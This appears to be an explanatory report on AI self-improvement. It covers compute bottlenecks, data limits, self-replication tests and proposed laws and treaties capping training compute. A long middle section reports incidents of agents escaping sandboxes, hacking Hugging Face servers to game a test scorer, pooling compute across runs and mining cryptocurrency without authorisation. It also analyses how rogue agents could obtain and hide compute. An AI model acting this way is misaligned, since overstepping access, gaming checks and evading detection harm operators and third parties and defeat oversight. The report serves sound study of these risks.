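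Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) weakens that answer. It discusses experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To reach the same result, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Some of what looks like a decade of steady software progress may therefore come from a few inventions that became more beneficial as developers trained larger models, and that source of progress would end if compute stayed fixed.

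Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate their results across about five orders of magnitude to reach the size of modern training runs, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Epoch AI also notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is a more likely reason than the effect of size.

Forethought's last argument is that AI research has several possible routes to rapid progress, including small experiments, better scaffolds and more careful experimental design, and that only one of them has to work without much extra compute. The small loops in the previous section show that some routes need little compute, but they have not yet shown that any of these routes can sustain rapid progress for long.

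Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. It expects a bottleneck in that range to make little difference until AI labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests that the bottleneck would matter sooner. With α = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labor raises the pace 32-fold if ρ is 0, where there is no ceiling. If ρ is −0.2, the same increase raises the pace only about 10-fold, though that is still a very large speedup.

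The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (the actual compute times the gain in efficiency) by 100,000 within a year. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives about a 15 percent chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a year.

### The time each generation takes

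The equations above treat progress as continuous, but a model must be trained before it can help build its successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines how this delay affects runaway growth. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time.

In many continuous models, capability reaches infinity on a finite date if its rate of growth is proportional to capability raised to any power above 1. Nobody expects a literal infinity, but such a model may describe a real explosion well until some limit takes over. Ord shows that when improvement comes in steps, reaching infinity by a finite date takes two things:

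- The generation times, added together without end, must have a finite total.
- The improvements, added together without end, must have no finite total.

If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months. Infinitely many generations would then fit into two years, so even a fixed improvement in each would add up to unlimited improvement in that time. If each generation instead takes 12 months divided by its number (12, 6, 4, 3, …), the times also approach zero, but their total grows without limit. If a generation can never take less than one month, at most twelve fit into a year, no matter how large each improvement is.

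Training makes such a minimum likely. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, which allows about four full generations a year. On a fixed cluster, training time falls only if the next model needs less arithmetic. The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section takes 12 days to train on 1,024 H100s. Halving the arithmetic would cut that to six days, but a developer might instead train a more capable model that still takes 12. Waiting for chips or for a person's approval also adds to the generation time.

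Some loops are much faster. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, and a developer can train an existing model further instead of training a new one from scratch. Ord expects loops that change only a small part of the system to run out of gains quickly if the rest stays the same. Chan and colleagues say repeated further training might avoid the need for long training runs, but that it is unclear how far this approach can go.

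Ord therefore expects any explosion to go through phases. AI first shortens the generation time, so growth speeds up. Once that time can't get any shorter, growth may continue at a steady but much higher percentage rate. Eventually it levels off as AI capability approaches some limit.

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but growth could still be dangerously fast. A measure that starts at 2 and squares itself every three months would pass 65,000 in a year. Ord also points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, society would face a decade of progress every year, even without runaway growth.

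### The data bottleneck

A model also needs training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers already supplement this text with synthetic data, which AI systems produce. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt millions of problems, a program can check the answers, and the correct attempts become training data.

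People disagree about how far this method extends. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that AI researchers could find a learning method that needs far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that this is possible. An AI with such a method might learn mostly in digital environments and need only a little real-world data to confirm that its skills carry over.

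Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the necessary data does not exist yet, because designing good experiments, running enormous clusters and making chips depend on knowledge that experts have never written down. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, it would take months to gather enough data for a first attempt, which would probably fail. He expects such delays to stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years.

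Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, describes a similar limit. His team needs experts in attacking AI systems to design its tasks, and few are available to hire. His experience is good evidence about current methods, but weaker evidence about what much better AI systems could do without those experts.

Synthetic data also requires compute, because someone has to run a model to produce it. Transformer cites guesses that developers use around 20 percent of their compute to generate data. A developer short of human data can therefore use more compute instead, unless it is short of compute too. A lack of data may matter less in AI research than in medicine or law, since an agent can immediately measure whether a new training program works better.

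### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress could already accelerate without more chips or human staff. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their figures, raising the index by one point requires software to become about 15 percent more efficient, and efficiency has historically risen about one for one with research effort. Each added point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

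They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive with AI. The staff estimate is probably too high, and it covers only their own work, whereas the threshold concerns all research effort, including experiments. A compute bottleneck would lower this percentage.

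The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, the recent rate would be 15 percent, which is at the threshold. If productivity only doubled in total, a gain closer to what technical workers reported in a METR survey, the average would be about 4 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

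### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu planned such trials in 2025. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such an experiment among the evidence they wanted from AI companies, and acknowledged its cost. They suggested using AI agents in place of human researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

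Doubling one input would be a weak test. In the example with α = 0.5, doubling labor raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if σ is 2, and random differences between teams could easily hide a gap that small. Increasing labor tenfold multiplies output by 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.3 if σ is 2, a much easier difference to detect. Few companies could give a team ten times as many people, but many could give it ten times as many agents, so the version of the test with AI labor may be more informative and cheaper.

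Measuring progress would still be difficult. METR wrote in July 2026 that it is very hard to run an accurate experiment on how much AI helps researchers. A short trial on small models also wouldn't show whether the improvements carry over to large ones, and few organizations besides the leading developers have the machines to check.

Two smaller studies offer partial evidence. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had Codex research eight topics, first using Nvidia's A6000 workstation chips and then using eight much faster H100s. Its papers did not consistently improve, and their score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concludes that poor experimental design, rather than compute, limited the papers. But it found that automated reviewers rate AI-written papers more generously than people do, so the scores may have missed real differences.

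*ComputeWise* (2026) measured how well agents use the GPUs they have. Across 148 runs on a simulated GPU, 52 percent of the GPU time went to work the task needed, 22 percent went to work it did not need, and the GPU sat idle for the other 26 percent. Better planning could therefore replace some compute, but eliminating all the waste would fit only about 1.9 times as much useful work into the same GPU time. That figure may be too high for ordinary research, because the study kept only tasks on which agents persistently wasted time.

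## AI agents that used machines without permission

AI agents have also used machines without permission, most extensively in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents ran programs on another company's servers. Unauthorized access to any one company's machines has typically lasted days. The agents used it mainly to exchange messages and gather information, and in one case to mine cryptocurrency. No published account of these cases describes an AI system training or improving itself on these machines.

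### Tests of self-replication

An AI system self-replicates when it copies itself to another machine and runs there. To do this, it has to obtain a model's weights, find a machine, start the copy and keep it running. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, scores these steps separately. Its tasks are simplified versions of real ones, such as buying computing from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best model's score for each step in the third quarter of 2025.

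| Step | Best model's score |
|---|---|
| Obtain weights | 80% |
| Obtain compute | 84% |
| Replicate onto compute | 46% |
| Persist on compute | 70% |

The institute gives no separate score for paying. It groups money with obtaining compute, as an early step that models handled well.

To replicate, a system would have to complete all four steps in a row. If success at one step did not affect the next, a model with the top score in every area would do this about 22 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70). A real attempt would also have to go unnoticed, and the UK AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. But on 11 of the 20 evaluations, success rates rose from less than 5 percent for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60 percent for two models by summer 2025. The scores are now over a year old and probably understate what the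 models of late 2026 can do.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Shanghai AI Laboratory test of whether an agent that already has some machines will take more. The researchers put agents in charge of a service on a cluster and told them to keep it available. An automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service to free up resources. To complete the task, an agent had to set up a separate copy that would last.

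Eighteen of the 21 model variants started an extra copy in at least one run, but only seven ever completed the task. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed it in 70 percent of its runs. Many agents also started more copies than they needed. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded three copies in 90 percent of its runs and completed the task in 40 percent. These agents had permission to manage the cluster, and their instructions gave them a reason to add copies. The results are therefore better evidence that agents overuse machines they control than that they can obtain new ones. Most of the tested models date from 2024 and 2025.

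In May 2026, Palisade Research published a test of whether AI agents could break into a machine and start a working copy of a model there. The success rate had risen within a year from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's. But the machines were deliberately vulnerable, and outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that the largest models could spread this way.

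### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it did not plan to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents instead exchanged messages through an internal server, got online and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

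| Machines or accounts | When | What the agents used them for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal software server | From July 8 | Exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| A customer's isolated environment at Modal, a cloud company | From July 9 | Looking for test solutions, then as a base for later activity |
| Hugging Face's servers | July 11 to 13 | Running code and copying data |
| An OpenAI research cluster | July 19, after six days of activity on internal networks | Administrator access, which reached stored passwords and keys |

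OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's timeline, cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026). The agents also used accounts at four outside services. They used one to relay traffic and one to store data, and only read from the other two. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. The only customer content they opened was solutions to ExploitGym and a related test.

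METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, covers July 7 to 13. About 1,200 agents used the message board in that period, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim.

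Many of the agents had been stuck on tasks with no solution. OpenAI reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI puts more weight than METR does on agents looking up answers online, but both explain the attack as an attempt to pass the test. The attack did not help. The agents already had the text they needed, but they kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do.

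Computing power played a smaller part. In a short summary of the investigation, one of the three investigators lists access to shared infrastructure among the agents' other reasons for joining (Greenblatt, 2026). The message board also let agents combine the computing power of runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. The agent that started the main board handed its work to another agent that had the same task and a larger budget. Limits on individual agents therefore did not limit how much computing power the group could put into one goal.

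The attack on Hugging Face faded after many agents' runs stopped on July 12. METR does not know why so many stopped then. The activity inside OpenAI continued until July 19, when a security alert led staff to investigate and start shutting down the test runs. The next day they closed the container service for training, and OpenAI later quarantined the internal model's weights. The agents had sent commands to outside machines, but their models ran on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs.

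OpenAI could have acted sooner. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first message for others on May 12, during training, and agents had reached the internet by May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7, but the agents had a new message board a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The unauthorized activity lasted almost ten weeks from the first message, with an interruption in early July.

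### Cryptocurrency mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba-linked team's paper on its ROME model, reports that an agent the team was training used some of the team's accelerators to mine cryptocurrency. The agent's instructions did not mention mining, and its tasks did not require it.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, and they coincided with the agent running code. The team then found in the logs that the agent had started the actions itself.

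That is good evidence that the agent caused the mining, but the paper gives no number of chips, hours or coins, so the mining could have used a noticeable share of the cluster or a few idle chips. The team describes it as a side effect of reinforcement learning but doesn't show how the training led to it. The agent opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer, but it mined on chips that the team had already set aside for the training run, although the headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) suggests an escape.

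### Whether any agent trained itself

OpenAI's agents used the outside machines to run commands, pass on traffic and store data. The ROME agent took chips away from training. In Palisade's test, the agents started copies of a finished model and did not train it. Claude and GPT installed Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than copies of themselves because they cannot reach their own weights, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

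Unauthorized behavior may still have shaped a model indirectly. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs for its internal model, agents cheated more and more often by searching for hidden files and probing the systems around them. The training rewarded this cheating, which may have made the finished model more likely to do the same in July. But OpenAI's training process changed the weights on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI does not suggest that the agents planned it.

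### One borrowed server and a cluster held for weeks

A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of accelerator memory. An agent that used one without permission could run four copies of the first section's 70-billion-parameter model but could not train all its weights, which takes at least 1,120 GB. The agent could also run the model in Palisade's test but not fully train it. That model's 119 GB weight file fits on two H100s, but full training would need about 950 GB if the file uses 2 bytes per weight, or about 1,900 GB if it uses 1 byte.

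| Task for a 70-billion-parameter model | H100s | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy | 2 | As long as the copy is in use |
| Further training on a billion tokens | 16 | 18 hours |
| Training from scratch on a trillion tokens | 1,024 | 12 days |

The servers that OpenAI's agents entered at Hugging Face process datasets, which does not usually require accelerators. On the very generous assumption that each of the 41 servers had eight H100s and the agents kept all of them for two and a half days, they would have had about 19,700 chip-hours, or 7 percent of what the trillion-token run needs. That would have been enough for 68 rounds of further training, or nearly 700 of the small $80 experiments from the first section.

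Brief unauthorized access could therefore support some kinds of self-improvement. An agent can rewrite its scaffold without its own accelerators, as long as it can keep calling a model. With access to one H100, it could run a loop like autoresearch on a tiny model. Training a large successor is much harder, because the agent would have to use a thousand connected chips for almost two weeks without their owner finding out.

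### Whether rogue agents could obtain much more

METR argued in November 2024 that rogue agents (AI agents that operate outside anyone's control) could obtain substantial computing power. It found no decisive barrier to their spreading on a large scale. It estimated that they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 percent of the money criminals make from business email fraud. They could use that money to rent machines or buy gaming chips from ordinary shops, and spread the hardware over many small clusters that the authorities would struggle to find.

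At $2.74 an hour, $100 million would rent about 4,200 H100s for a year. That many chips could finish the trillion-token run in three days if they were all in one place. The sums in METR's argument are therefore large enough to pay for serious AI research, if the agents can use the money to get machines and keep them.

In 2026 the shortage of accelerators and ordinary account checks made it difficult even for honest customers to buy large-scale access. Stealing access avoids the seller, but the shortage also makes theft harder, because owners who keep all their accelerators busy are more likely to notice when some are diverted to other work.

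Gaming chips are easier to buy, but they have much less memory. A top gaming card holds about 32 GB, so running the 70-billion-parameter model takes five of them. Thirty-five would have just enough memory for the full training state and none left for the calculations. METR's scattered clusters would therefore be far more useful for running many copies of an existing agent than for training a better one.

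Slow connections between the clusters add to this problem. In the first section's example, each of sixteen groups of chips had to send about 260 GB after every training step. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is fast for a home or small office, this takes 35 minutes. Over a run of 10,000 steps, the transfers alone would take eight months. Some training methods, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. With one exchange every 500 steps, the transfers would take about 12 hours. Such methods make training over ordinary connections possible, but each site would still need enough chips to hold the whole training state.

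Experts disagree more about whether anyone would notice an agent copying itself than about whether it could. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that copying a full language model is nothing like sending a small worm across a network, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently do it because of the resources it needs. Other experts in the article expected a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes to stand out on a monitored company network. It would stand out less in a data center that handles AI models, where files of that size are routine, than in an ordinary office. The 119 GB file from Palisade's test would take 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second.

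The incidents support both sides. Monitoring caught the mining at Alibaba and the intrusion at OpenAI, and neither group of agents kept its access permanently. But OpenAI took 11 days to detect activity its agents had begun on July 8, even though they were running on its own systems and it had already dealt with a similar problem that month. The known cases are also only those that someone detected, so they may make detection look more reliable than it is.

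Rogue agents would also have to compete with others for machines. Criminals already break into poorly protected servers to mine cryptocurrency, and some use programs that remove competing ones so they can have the whole machine. A server that an agent can easily enter is probably easy for others to enter too, which makes it a poor place for an experiment that has to run for weeks. Even OpenAI's agents, which were trying to cooperate, got in each other's way. In one message OpenAI published, an agent complained that another agent's programs on Hugging Face's servers were blocking its own, and that requests to pause had gone unanswered.

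Most of these obstacles are smaller inside a company that develops AI. The chips are already there, fast cables connect them, and the agents have accounts. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a 2026 METR study of "rogue deployments," in which an AI system inside such a company would start running without authorization. The article attributes the motive to training, which rewards agents for solving a problem, or appearing to, by whatever means they find. An agent with a hard enough problem might take extra compute because it helps with the problem, without wanting to escape or build a successor.

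Such an agent would still have to hide its use of the chips from colleagues who want them. Taking a thousand H100s would delay other people's experiments within hours, but taking a few dozen might not. The team training ROME learned about the mining from a firewall. The training results had not shown earlier that some of the chips were being used for something else.

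## Proposed laws and treaties to limit compute for self-improvement

The European Union and California use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, but neither limits how much of their own compute developers may spend on self-improvement. Members of the US Congress have proposed bans that would go much further. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, would cap training runs worldwide.

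### What binding law requires

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the computing used to develop a model before release, including generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The provider of a model above the threshold must test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

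These duties apply only once the model reaches the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation, also exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that kept a model for its own research could rely on both exemptions. A regulator could argue that a model that helps build the next commercial one is essential to a product, but the Act does not settle the point.

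California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally and from models that get around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

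A developer in California could therefore give 100,000 accelerators to an unsupervised improvement loop, as long as the developer followed its own published plan. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would also set its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

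### Company thresholds for automated research

The largest developers' safety policies set thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, treats its threshold as met if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

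Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and software efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubled progress would therefore be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. If compute still grew only threefold, software would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year.

The table compares this policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

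| Company and level | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers, or AI progress doubles | Log all critical AI development, strengthen security, test models' tendencies, publish externally reviewed reports |
| OpenAI, "High" | Each researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strengthen security |
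| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Using AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthen security and review safety before large internal deployments |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team improving AI algorithms, at similar cost | Strengthen security further, with the same review |

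None of these responses caps the compute that a company may give to automated research. OpenAI's has the clearest promise to stop, but at a much higher speed than Anthropic's threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to a doubling but far from OpenAI's factor of five. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold, whereas Anthropic told investors only that it might do so soon.

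Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic's old policy committed the company to stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because competitors might continue anyway. It still promises to delay development if it reaches the automated-research threshold with a clear lead, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant.

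The new policy does make internal use more visible. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must cover any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research." If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. By contrast, SB 53's quarterly summaries go to a state office instead of the public.

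### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill on September 23, 2026 that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A release summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

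The bill uses compute mainly to set the scope of its temporary pause, which would cover work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That much computing costs about $19 million at H100 rental prices, so the pause could affect a well-funded startup as well as the largest companies. It would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president or Senate that was slow to fill the posts could therefore prolong the pause.

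Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. In some cases, violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill's separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" bears more directly on self-improvement. It defines these as any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the ability to:

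- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that the ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. It would also cover systems that a company uses only internally, which are a gap in the EU's law.

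The magazine objects that the ban would cover AI already in use, because the sponsors say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI." It concedes that people could debate whether the recent speedup counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier. This is a strong objection to Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Read literally, the self-modification trait would also cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, an academic project that cost $22,000.

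Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach."

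Sanders had already tried to limit the supply of compute in March 2026, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. Developers could keep using their existing data centers, including for self-improvement.

### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

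In early November, a day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI." RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on November 11, Casar called for a "skinny bill" on the subject in the next Congress and thought it might attract some Republicans.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had planned a similar measure in September. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that his Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist.

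A narrow bill would need to define "recursive self-improvement" precisely. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the earlier bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, says the term often means full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. A ban on that alone would not affect current practice at OpenAI and Anthropic, because people there still choose the research goals. A developer could comply by having one employee approve experiments in large batches.

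A ban on greatly accelerated research would cover more, but a developer would have trouble knowing when it had broken the law. Even METR's study inside Anthropic could only narrow the speedup to between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace. That range may be acceptable for a company's reporting threshold, but it is too wide for a criminal offense. A limit on compute would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and the hours they run.

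### MIRI's treaty draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, build their proposal on such counting. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an executive council, which other powerful countries could later join. Two thresholds would apply to each new training run:

1. Up to 10^22 FLOP, a developer could train without approval.
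2. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it would need approval and the coalition would monitor the run.
3. Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would ban the run.

The trillion-token run from the first section, at 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, would fall in the middle group. Two open-weight models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is more than the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, since the draft aims to preserve current applications.

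To enforce these limits, the coalition would first find the world's AI chips. Owners would have to report them, and governments would compare the reports with sales records, power use, intelligence and whistleblower tips. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies make them. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

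The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. At the speeds assumed in the first section, sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A group that stayed within the chip limit could secretly run a medium-sized job without approval, but a job large enough to be banned would take years.

Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. They would first determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. For approved training runs, they would also check that the developer used only permitted methods, possibly from a fixed list. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips could later replace many inspections.

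### Small experiments under a training cap

A threshold for individual training runs does not apply to the combined compute of thousands of small experiments. The small $80 experiment from the first section uses 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, and the table shows how many such experiments add up to each threshold.

| Training compute | Rule that uses it | Rental cost on H100s | Equivalent number of small experiments |
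|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft, approval required above this | $19,000 | 240 |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft, training banned above this | $1.9 million | 24,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU duties, Sanders and Casar's pause | $19 million | 240,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53, Risk Evaluation Act | $190 million | 2.4 million |

A developer could run any of these numbers of experiments without any one of them approaching the threshold. Karpathy's 700 autoresearch experiments would together use less than 1 percent of 10^22 FLOP. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its scaffold without training any weights, so its compute would not count toward a training threshold.

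A cap on the size of training runs would still stop a developer from using its discoveries to train a much larger successor. The cap would severely limit self-improvement if useful research needs experiments close to the size of the leading models. If small experiments are enough, it would mainly delay training the successor.

A cap could also make small experiments more informative about the largest model a developer is allowed to train, because their results would not have to be extrapolated as far. The $80 experiment used about 1/2,400,000 of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, but about 1/24,000 of the compute of a 10^24 FLOP run.

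Scher and colleagues recognize the problem and propose restricting the research itself. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in three and a half years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computing in a year, so a small group could train the model illegally on hardware that nobody inspects.

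Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Their treaty would therefore ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, as well as research that would make violations harder to detect. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews with researchers, intelligence gathering and whistleblower programs.

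They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. AI agents weaken that argument, because monitoring those people would not show what agents were doing for everyone else. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research, and anyone with one GPU can run autoresearch.

Scher and colleagues warn in their proposal that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control the running of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more invasive. They considered their plan sufficient if implemented in 2025, but the condition they warned about has since partly come true. An inspector who can tell that a chip is running a model may not know whether the model is answering customers or designing a better algorithm.

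Laws or treaties could also limit each developer's total research compute over a month or a year. This would count every small experiment and prevent the kind of shift that OpenAI saw when it restricted Astra. But it would also restrict safety research, unless inspectors could reliably distinguish it from other research.

### Evasion, lost benefits and rival states

Finding secret projects would not stop a country from breaking the treaty openly. The draft leaves existing data centers standing, so a government could expel the inspectors and, at the speeds assumed earlier, use 100,000 H100s to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their supply chain could increase the time needed to a decade or more. They chose not to require this in order to preserve today's uses of AI, and would rely on early detection, sanctions and,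 if necessary, action to disrupt the project.

Governments could also abuse the power to watch researchers and control data centers. The draft responds that an unregulated race could be worse, because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. It also suggests limiting governments' power through narrow legal authority and oversight by several countries. This response would do little to reassure someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, since the surveillance would begin immediately.

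The halt might last for decades, which would delay the benefits of more capable AI. Chan and colleagues point out that automated research could bring those benefits much sooner, and Casar hopes that AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. The treaty would still allow specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues accept the remaining loss because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. A reader who thinks the risk is far smaller could reasonably reject that trade-off.

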